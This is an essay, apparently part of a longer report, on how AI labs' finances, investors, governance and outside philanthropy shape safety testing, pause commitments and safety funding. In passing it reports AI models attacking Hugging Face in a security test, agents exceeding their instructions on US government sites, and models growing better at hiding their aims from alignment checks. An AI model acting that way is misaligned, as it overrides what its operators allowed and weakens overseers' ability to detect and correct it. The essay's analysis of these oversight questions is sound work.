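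The larger problem is that Olson's count doesn't define a safety role. A lab with 5,000 employees might have 100 people studying how to control future models, 100 testing new models for dangerous abilities and 300 stopping customers from misusing current ones. Its safety share would be 2%, 4% or 10%, depending on which groups count as safety. Some work also has both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer and easier to sell.

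AI companies have disclosed little about how many of their staff work on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, gave a number. It reported more than ten, on a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams without giving their size. xAI didn't return the survey, and the index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

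Other estimates have similar gaps. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 full-time technical safety workers across the whole field, including nonprofits. Its figures for the labs rely partly on published research, so they probably miss people whose work stays internal. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimated the safety share of each lab's published research over time. Its margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind overlapped or nearly did, and it includes the caveat that the sources weren't comparable, because Google DeepMind's data came from an index of papers and the other two labs' came from company websites. Some machine-written reference sites give exact percentages for each lab's safety budget without a source. These percentages are worthless as evidence because no lab has published figures that could support them.

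Job advertisements indicate where AI companies are directing new money. Epoch AI found that the share of open roles in sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These figures reflect hiring plans rather than current staff, but the increase is consistent with the pressure that large computing bills put on companies to sell more.

Salaries are unlikely to limit safety work. If each of Olson's 373 people cost $1 million a year, together they would cost less than two days of the computing Anthropic has to pay for in the year to September 2027. A rich lab could double its safety staff at almost any interest rate, but giving them chips and time before a release would be harder because the lab needs both for its next model.

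### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by that date.

The last words of that promise limited it to a fixed amount of computing, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, that share would fall from 20% in 2023 to 6.7% in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 0.7% in 2026.

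Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not published how much computing the team used, but Leike's account supports the report. He resigned that month, saying that his team had struggled to get computing and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI then broke up the team. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cited a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. A year later, the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety capacity.

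OpenAI had plenty of money. Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion, and investors were eager to put in more. But chips were scarce, and OpenAI also needed them to serve ChatGPT's users. Plentiful capital doesn't protect a safety team's share of computing power when a company can't quickly get more chips.

### Less time for tests

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its most capable models from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can replace many routine checks, but it is less useful for discovering abilities that nobody thought to check for. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of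 the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Outside testers still get little time. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that they had given an outside evaluator between two and three weeks of continuous access before a release. OpenAI also said that outside safety tests finished only after its staff were using the model widely, which leaves any danger inside the company untested for a while.

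Testing time costs a lab more as its sales grow. Anthropic's customers were paying about $222 million a day in October 2026. If a new model raised sales by 10%, each extra week of testing would postpone about $155 million of revenue, far more than the testers' pay. A rich lab can easily afford the tests but also loses more by waiting for them. Mining companies face the same trade-off when metal prices rise.

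Labs also skip some tests that need money more than time. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship models the institute assessed. Such a trial tests whether people with the model's help are better at causing harm than people without it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safety measures the company needs as its models become more capable. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't put those measures in place in time, regardless of what other companies did.

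Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic's stated reason is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, so strict measures that one company follows regardless of what its competitors do could be counterproductive. If a careful lab stopped, less careful companies would have the most advanced models.

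Parallax, a blog and so a weaker source, gives two more reasons for the change. Ambiguous evidence about whether a model had crossed a threshold was making the public case for safety less clear, and a political climate hostile to regulation made the strict promise easy to attack. It also reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said the old rule had pressured teams to play down how capable their models were.

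Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February, so at a 12% discount rate, a three-month delay to all its profits would have cost its owners about $11 billion. Staff who measured a model's abilities under the old rule were deciding whether the company would bear that cost, which explains the pressure to misreport. A softer rule makes misreporting less tempting, but it also weakens the consequences of a bad result.

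Critics object that the new promise lapses in the conditions that call for it. A lab is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and in a close race no lab has a significant lead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality during the third quarter of 2026. If so, the promise to delay might not have applied for part of the year in which it took effect. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

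Anthropic was not the first to retreat, as the index's comparison of policies shows.

| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safety measures fall behind | Delay only while it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models with "medium" risk or less after safeguards | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
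| Google DeepMind | "Would" put release or development on hold | "May" do so in version 2.0, no pledge from version 3.0 |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical risk level | Develop with safeguards at that level |

Google and Meta fund most of their AI from advertising, yet they weakened their safety policies too, so a need for investors' money can't be the common cause. Competition is a more likely cause, though cheap capital can intensify it by helping more rivals keep competing.

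The timing of Anthropic's change is also weak evidence that investors caused it. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round on February 12, twelve days before the new policy. Those investors bought shares while the strict promise was still in force, so it had not deterred them, though they may have expected the change or never believed that Anthropic would stop. Anthropic has also given up revenue on principle. Before June 2026 it lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

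In principle, conditional promises could let every lab slow down without losing its place, if each promised to slow down as long as the others did and could check that they were complying. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause on such terms, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies' proposals leave out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Until those terms are settled, a single careless company can release all the others from their promises.

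### What legal structures can and cannot block

Some labs have adopted legal structures meant to protect safety from investor pressure. The simplest is the public benefit corporation, which both Anthropic and OpenAI use. Directors of an ordinary company who gave up profit for the public's sake could face a lawsuit from shareholders. Directors of a benefit corporation have a good defense if they delay a model, because they are legally required to consider more than profit. But they decide how to balance profit against those other interests. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the requirement, so members of the public can't sue under it even if they think a release is reckless.

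A company can also give up benefit corporation status. xAI adopted it in Nevada in April 2023 and dropped it in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until May 2025.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the company's board and can remove the directors it chose. The board can replace a chief executive who ignores safety. According to Parallax, the Trust gained its majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became a director. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause seven weeks earlier, so that decision doesn't show how a board with a Trust majority would have voted.

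The Trust doesn't approve individual training runs, and others can overrule it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as giving that power to the founders and employees acting together, and describes the trustees as suited to good corporate governance rather than to AI safety. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that nobody at or around Anthropic can now stop the next training run under a rule the company accepted in advance. It considers the scaling policy, customers, computing suppliers, public shareholders and the Trust as possible checks, and rejects each. The essay understates the Trust's power, since a chief executive who could lose the job has a reason to listen to the trustees. But replacing a chief executive takes time, and a training run could finish first.

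The founders' 50.1% of Anthropic's votes prevents outside shareholders from replacing them with managers who would move faster, but it also prevents shareholders who want more caution from forcing the founders to slow down. Its effect on safety therefore depends on who holds the votes, initially Anthropic's seven co-founders. Mark Zuckerberg has majority control of Meta's votes, and Meta's safety scores are much lower than Anthropic's.

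A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company, and under the terms the Delaware attorney general announced in October 2025, it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On paper this is a more direct check than Anthropic's Trust, but the foundation, unlike Anthropic's trustees, has a very large financial interest in the company, worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the foundation $6.5 billion, about a quarter of the $25 billion it has promised to spend on health and on resilience to AI. Below the committee, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group, a power the index recommends they give up.

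Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. The Future of Life Institute could not identify a body there that could halt a release without senior executives' consent.

These structures may themselves raise the cost of capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's public purpose could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Investors who wanted a return of 12.25% a year instead of 12% would value a payoff ten years away 2.2% lower, a difference of about $21 billion on a valuation of $965 billion. If there was such a discount, it did not stop Anthropic from raising $91.6 billion in its public share sale.

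None of these arrangements lets an outsider make the decision. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that labs should run like nuclear plants. A regulator can shut down a nuclear plant, which is one likely reason profit-seeking owners did not make the plants less safe.

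### Do labs with cheaper capital get better safety ratings?

The index gives the best available comparison. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. A company's overall score is the average of its six grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Lab | Main source of money | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share sales | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
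| OpenAI | Share sales | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's earnings and bonds | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | Its own earnings and bonds | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX | 0.65 | D- | F |

The top three labs are almost level on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, and on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. These are the two areas that spending can most directly improve. Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from governance, openness and its record on current harms.

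Alphabet and Meta have the cheapest capital of the five because they can pay for AI from profits and borrow as safe companies. Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI plausibly follow in that order, with OpenAI last because it depends most on further fundraising. The rank correlation between this order and the order of safety scores is −0.1, practically no relationship. A value of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 that one reversed the other. Swapping SpaceX and OpenAI changes the correlation to 0.2. Outside the five, Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest companies, scored 0.87, and the much smaller Z.ai scored 0.88.

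The result is different if access to capital is measured by private fundraising. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised far more from private investors than any other developers, and they have the two highest scores. Abundant money may pay for safety. It is also possible that a reputation for safety attracts investors and customers, or that companies that have to persuade outsiders publish more about themselves.

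The scores are also imperfect measures of safety. The experts relied mainly on public documents and company statements, which they could not verify, so a secretive lab with good practices would score badly. They couldn't assess what labs spend to protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Other ratings measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, which is useful to customers but is weak evidence of whether a lab would delay a release.

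Even perfectly accurate safety scores would prove little about the effect of the cost of capital, because there are only five companies to compare. Five labs can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings match a given order exactly or with one pair of neighbors swapped, so chance alone would produce agreement that close about 4% of the time. Looser agreement would be unremarkable, and a researcher who tried several definitions of cheap capital would probably find one that seemed to predict the safety ranking.

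Following the same lab over time avoids some of these problems, because its founders and culture change less than its finances. Between the index's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Anthropic raised $95 billion and stayed at C+. OpenAI raised $122 billion and its score slipped slightly. xAI gained a richer parent when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and its grade fell from D to F. These three cases show no sign that more money improved a lab's safety within half a year, though new staff and tests would take longer than that to affect a grade.

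## How investors react to pauses and safety warnings

Safety decisions can also change a lab's cost of capital. If investors lower a lab's valuation because it paused, the lab has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount in its next funding round, which gives its managers a financial reason not to pause. If investors reward caution, cheaper capital offsets part of the cost of safety work.

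### What a pause costs shareholders and what it can save them

A pause delays revenue, which lowers a lab's value, but it may also prevent an accident that would bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost customers. At a discount rate of 12%, a two-week delay costs shareholders 0.4% of the company's value and a three-month delay costs them 2.8%. A two-week pause therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of an accident that wipes out the shareholders by more than 0.4 percentage points, and a three-month pause does if it lowers that chance by more than 2.8 points.

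A lab loses far more if it pauses alone. If a three-month pause also cost it a tenth of its future profits to rivals that kept working, the lab would lose 12.5% of its value, compared with 2.8% if it lost no profits to rivals. At Anthropic's November valuation of about $1.5 trillion, that is $188 billion instead of $42 billion. Investors who own every leading lab would mind less, because the customers that one lab loses go to another. Axios expected most institutional investors to buy the big AI companies as a group.

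A fall in the share price doesn't always mean a higher cost of capital. If a pause only lowers expected profits, the shares fall until they offer the same expected yearly return as before. Shareholders demand a higher return only for risks they can't spread across many holdings. A lawsuit against one lab barely affects a portfolio of 500 companies, but an accident that shut down banks, or brought strict rules for the whole industry, would hurt many of those companies at once. Lenders charge more interest for both kinds of risk, because they gain nothing when a borrower does better than expected.

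### What happened to prices in 2026

| Date | Safety news | Prices | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a pause in some training | OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly | Reports of investors' disappointment with OpenAI's revenue |
| September 14 | First trading day after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for slower development | Nvidia −3.4%, Micron −5.3%, Intel −5.6%, SoftBank −10.7%, S&P 500 −0.5% | Ten-year Treasury yield touches 5%, oil rises, OpenAI puts off its share sale |
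| September 25 | OpenAI announces a second pause | OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly | OpenAI discloses incidents involving government websites |
| September 28 | Report that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly | First full trading day after the second pause became public |
| October 14–15 | None of note | CoreWeave −15%, insurance on Oracle's debt reaches 2.88% a year | Doubts about data-center debt |
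| November 18–19 | Critics call Anthropic unsafe on the day it prices its shares | Anthropic +17% on its first day, Nasdaq −2.3% | US share indexes at seven-month lows |

Investors reacted most clearly in September. Early that month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives," and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate global slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports that AI shares fell around the world the following Monday.

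To isolate the effect of such news, researchers subtract the move that a share would normally make on a day like that:

abnormal return = actual return − β × market return

Nvidia fell by 3.4% and the S&P 500 by 0.5%. Nvidia's abnormal return was −2.9% with a β of 1 and −2.4% with a β of 2, so most of the fall was specific to Nvidia or to AI.

Interest rates explain little of the fall in stocks. The ten-year yield rose from 4.96% on Friday to 4.98% at Monday's close, which lowers the present value of a payoff twenty years away by less than 0.4%. Traders put the chance of a Fed rate rise that Wednesday at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), but they had been expecting one for weeks.

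The pattern across companies is better evidence of why prices moved than the size of any one fall. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that chipmakers fell in Monday morning's trading while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1.4% and 2%. Software companies that investors had expected AI to undercut also rose, with Intuit closing 5.5% higher and Autodesk 7.8% higher. Higher oil prices or a higher Treasury yield would not normally raise those companies' shares and lower chipmakers', but slower AI progress could do both.

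Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the hyperscalers could respond to a slowdown by halting construction and relying on the data centers they already have. Revenue would keep growing while spending fell. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, made a similar point in a Chinese-language Xinhua report (2026), saying that slower capital spending could hurt earnings but improve free cash flow. Unlike a chipmaker that depends on new orders, a cloud company could stop building, so a shared slowdown might even lower its cost of capital by reducing how much it needs to borrow.

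Luria also doubted that the labs would slow down, since none had announced a moratorium on training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, argued that other developers would use any pause to catch up. Z.ai raised another $5 billion that same weekend. President Trump dismissed the call for restraint, which made a compulsory slowdown less likely. Investors who shared these doubts would have sold less than on news of a real pause, so the September fall may understate the effect of one.

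SoftBank's 10.7% drop may reflect both investors' judgment of OpenAI, in which it is a major investor, and a delay in SoftBank's payout. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027. The two pieces of news came out over the same weekend, so we can't separate their effects on the share price.

Even without such overlaps, one day's share-price move is weak evidence. If a share typically moves by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, an abnormal move of at least 2.9% in either direction would happen by chance on about one day in seven. Detecting an average effect of 1% would take about 16 comparable events, and there were only a handful in 2026. Chipmakers' shares also tend to move together, so a fall in five of them is much weaker evidence than five separate tests.

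### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's pauses are a more direct test of how a lab's own investors react, but the company is private, so it has no daily share price to show their reaction. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. By then it had restarted some of the work, but its largest planned run was still on hold, according to Liu's *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). The pause followed a July security test in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Altman still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later releases.

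Reports the same day described investors as unhappy with OpenAI, but for a different reason. Its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue over the same three months was more than $11.5 billion. A lab has less room to pause when investors already think it is losing ground.

Liu also describes the cost of monitoring, which lasts longer than a pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses computing equal to about 20% of the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. At that rate, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on monitored inference would spend another $2 billion a year on monitoring. Some commenters whom Liu cites suspected that labs might use safety pauses to hide training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is for safety or to hide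 a bad run, so an investor may treat it as a sign of trouble even when the lab is being careful.

OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It later gave the dates of the pause as September 20 to October 1, so investors didn't know about it for at least five days. It also said it expected to pause again. On Monday, September 28, the first full trading day after the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. Any move that day in the shares of OpenAI's partners would reflect both stories. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

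The cost of insuring AI companies' debt reached records in mid-October, two weeks after the second pause ended. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *AI还在疯狂烧钱，华尔街开始担心*, reports that five-year cover cost 2.88% a year for Oracle, 4.24% for SoftBank and more than 10% for CoreWeave. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) links the rise to worries about data centers that depend on future revenue, and doesn't cite safety as the cause. But a pause long enough to delay a lab's revenue would add to the same worries, so lenders would charge Oracle and CoreWeave more because of a safety decision at OpenAI.

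### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages of its S-1 to risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company share the concern. Its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Some models have become better at hiding their aims, and Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result." It described its safeguards as incomplete and admitted that people had already got around some of them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

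Buyers of the shares could take these warnings seriously and still pay full price. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who agreed would gain no protection by selling Anthropic shares and buying Treasury bonds, because extinction would make the bonds worthless too. A smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that courts traced to Anthropic's model, should affect the share price more, because it would hurt Anthropic but not most other investments. The length of the warnings is a poor guide to how worried managers or buyers are, because companies include them partly for legal protection.

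The political risks are more immediate. The government labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" during a dispute over the Pentagon's use of the company's models. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to hear the case. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, so a safety policy could reduce a lab's sales beyond the contract it gave up.

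Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes how both safety failures and stronger safeguards could hurt investors. A safety failure could bring legal liability, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers, and Anthropic has more to lose than most companies because safety is central to its brand. Stronger safeguards could slow its releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

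Anthropic's position on slowing down is consistent with the view that pausing alone is costly. In June, days after filing for the share sale, it argued in a report that the world should keep the option to slow AI development. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Its revised scaling policy is similarly conditional.

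### The share sale

Investors bought the shares anyway. On November 10, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it sold 980 million at $83, including about 24 million from existing shareholders, who received about $2 billion. The sale raised $81.3 billion in total, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought Anthropic's own proceeds to $91.6 billion.

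On the day Anthropic set the price, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company." The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also cited the company's retreat from its promise to pause, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The price is weak evidence of how the statement affected investors, because the banks had already been collecting orders for eight days.

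The first day of trading is a somewhat better test. *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, while the Nasdaq fell 2.3%. The 17% gain over the IPO price shows that neither 94 pages of risks nor a public rebuke kept the company from raising money on good terms. It isn't evidence that investors rewarded Anthropic for its safety record, because banks usually price new shares low enough to rise on the first day.

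### Could lenders and insurers reward safety?

Lenders already adjust interest rates to reward behavior in other fields. In 2017 the Dutch company Philips agreed with a group of banks on a €1 billion loan whose interest rate falls if the company's sustainability rating improves and rises if it worsens. A lender could tie an AI lab's interest rate to outside safety tests in the same way. But the discounts in such loans are usually a few basis points. On the $34.5 billion of debt behind Anthropic's chips, 5 basis points would save about $17 million a year, while a one-week delay to a model that would raise sales by 10% would postpone about $155 million of revenue. Broadcom's backstop also gives most of those lenders little reason to ask how Anthropic tests its models.

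An AI catastrophe could cost more than insurers can pay. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity to cover one. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even if a careful lab paid 1% a year for $300 million of cover and a careless one paid 2%, the difference would be only $3 million a year.

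Some insurers prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard contracts for American insurers, has offered wording that lets them exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. A lab whose policy includes this wording gets no cover for those harms, however careful it is. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, instead audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for the companies that sell them. Its policies cover ordinary failures such as leaked data, and a company that fails the audit has a reason to fix its product.

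In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts address the risk of uninsurable disasters by awarding extra damages after smaller accidents. If an AI system caused $100 million of harm in an incident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion, the lab would pay for the actual harm plus about $10 billion for the risk it took. Courts would have to accept a new basis for damages, and experts would have to agree on the odds. But damages that large would hurt shareholders while their shares still had value, giving investors a reason to ask about near misses before buying.

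## How outside safety funding depends on technology fortunes

Lenders and insurers do little to make labs careful, so much of the checking falls to outside researchers, who also need money. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyze the incident. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving eight months earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Several other large funders of safety research also rely on fortunes made in technology shares or digital currencies. Higher interest rates tend to lower the prices of those assets, so they could also shrink outside safety research.

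### FTX and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and it grew quickly while interest rates were near zero. By early 2022 investors valued it at $32 billion. That February, FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, whose interests included the safe development of AI. The fund's managers planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could spend up to $1 billion. By September the foundation had given $160 million to all causes, according to a Forbes figure cited in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (NunoSempere, 2022).

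FTX and its associates gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, according to The New York Times. Of that, $500 million was an investment in the AI developer Anthropic, leaving about $30 million for all the others.

Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in 2022 as the Fed raised rates. In November, customers tried to withdraw more than FTX could pay, and it filed for bankruptcy. The staff of its Future Fund resigned and warned that many promised grants would go unpaid. Falling prices exposed the shortfall in FTX's accounts, but the cause was fraud, for which a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. FTX is therefore a poor guide to how rate rises normally affect philanthropy.

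Grantees could also lose money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover some earlier payments. FTX's new managers considered reclaiming $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, as Nover reported for GZERO Media. Batycka reported in *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried’s fraud revelation* that Effective Ventures, a British charity, agreed to repay all $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate had until November 2024 to sue, so some grantees waited two years to learn whether they could keep the money.

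FTX owned about 7.8% of Anthropic when a judge approved the sale of its stake in early 2024, according to ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic*. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the bankruptcy estate sold most of the stake for $884 million, including nearly $500 million from a company linked to the government of Abu Dhabi. The estate later sold its remaining 15 million shares for over $450 million, according to Cryptonewz's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. The roughly $1.3 billion in proceeds went toward repaying the people and companies that FTX owed.

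Waiting to sell the stake would have brought in far more. Even if later funding rounds had diluted it by half, it would have been worth almost $60 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

### A fortune that lost half its value

Open Philanthropy's donors also lost a great deal in 2022, though only because markets fell. Its available assets lost almost half their value that year, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* by Alexander Berger, then one of its two chief executives. It had aimed to double its grants from about $400 million in 2021 and triple them by 2025. Instead it gave a little over $650 million in 2022 and dropped its targets for 2024 and 2025.

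The clearest cut was to global health. Open Philanthropy gave $350 million, instead of the planned $500 million, to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to save lives. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (2022) attributes the cut to the fall in assets, and adds that GiveWell had found more good opportunities than expected.

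FTX's former grantees now needed a new funder, which added to the pressure on safety grants. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and related work for several weeks. Its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in those areas over the previous 18 months and set a higher standard for new ones. They estimated that about 55% of the earlier spending would have met the new standard. But they expected total spending in these areas to hold steady or grow, because so many good projects had lost their funding.

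A foundation can maintain its grants after such a loss if it was spending less than it could afford. The formula for equal loan payments also gives the yearly budget that would use up a foundation's assets over a set time. With $20 billion, a 5% return and a 20-year horizon, the budget is $1.6 billion a year. If the assets halve, it falls to $800 million. A foundation that gives away $650 million a year can continue with less room to grow, but one that was already spending $1.6 billion must cut its grants in half. Higher interest rates offset part of the loss because the remaining money earns more. At a 7% return, the remaining $10 billion supports about $940 million a year. Even after the fall, Open Philanthropy's staff calculated that spending on AI and related risks could roughly double before it would use up the money set aside for them within 20 years.

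It is hard to tell from so few years whether safety funding is procyclical, rising and falling with the market. NunoSempere plotted Moskovitz's wealth against Open Philanthropy's grants and saw little correlation. A reader of the same chart saw a fairly strong one, with 2018 as the only clear exception. Both wealth and giving had mostly grown since the organization began, which would make them look related even if neither affected the other.

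Open Philanthropy's total giving rose to more than $750 million in 2023, after the fall, according to Berger. The loss of wealth changed its plans within months, but it slowed the growth of giving without reducing the total. FTX's grants stopped within days because they depended on a business that was still holding its customers' money, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna had already put billions of dollars into foundations.

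### Who pays for outside research now

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also promised $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, the research group that studied the loans behind Anthropic's chips.

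The table adds up estimates for 13 funders from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a nonprofit grantmaking platform updated on November 1.

| Funder | Source of money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
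| Macroscopic | Private funds | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | Various | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

These totals cover grants for AI safety and exclude research inside labs, government programs and donated computing. They are rough, partly because some funders give through others, so the same money can be counted twice. They also depend on definitions. The $409 million for Coefficient is larger than the organization's own figure of $351 million because it covers two whole grant programs. Even so, the 2026 total would pay for less than ten days of the computing that Anthropic has to buy in the year to September 2027.

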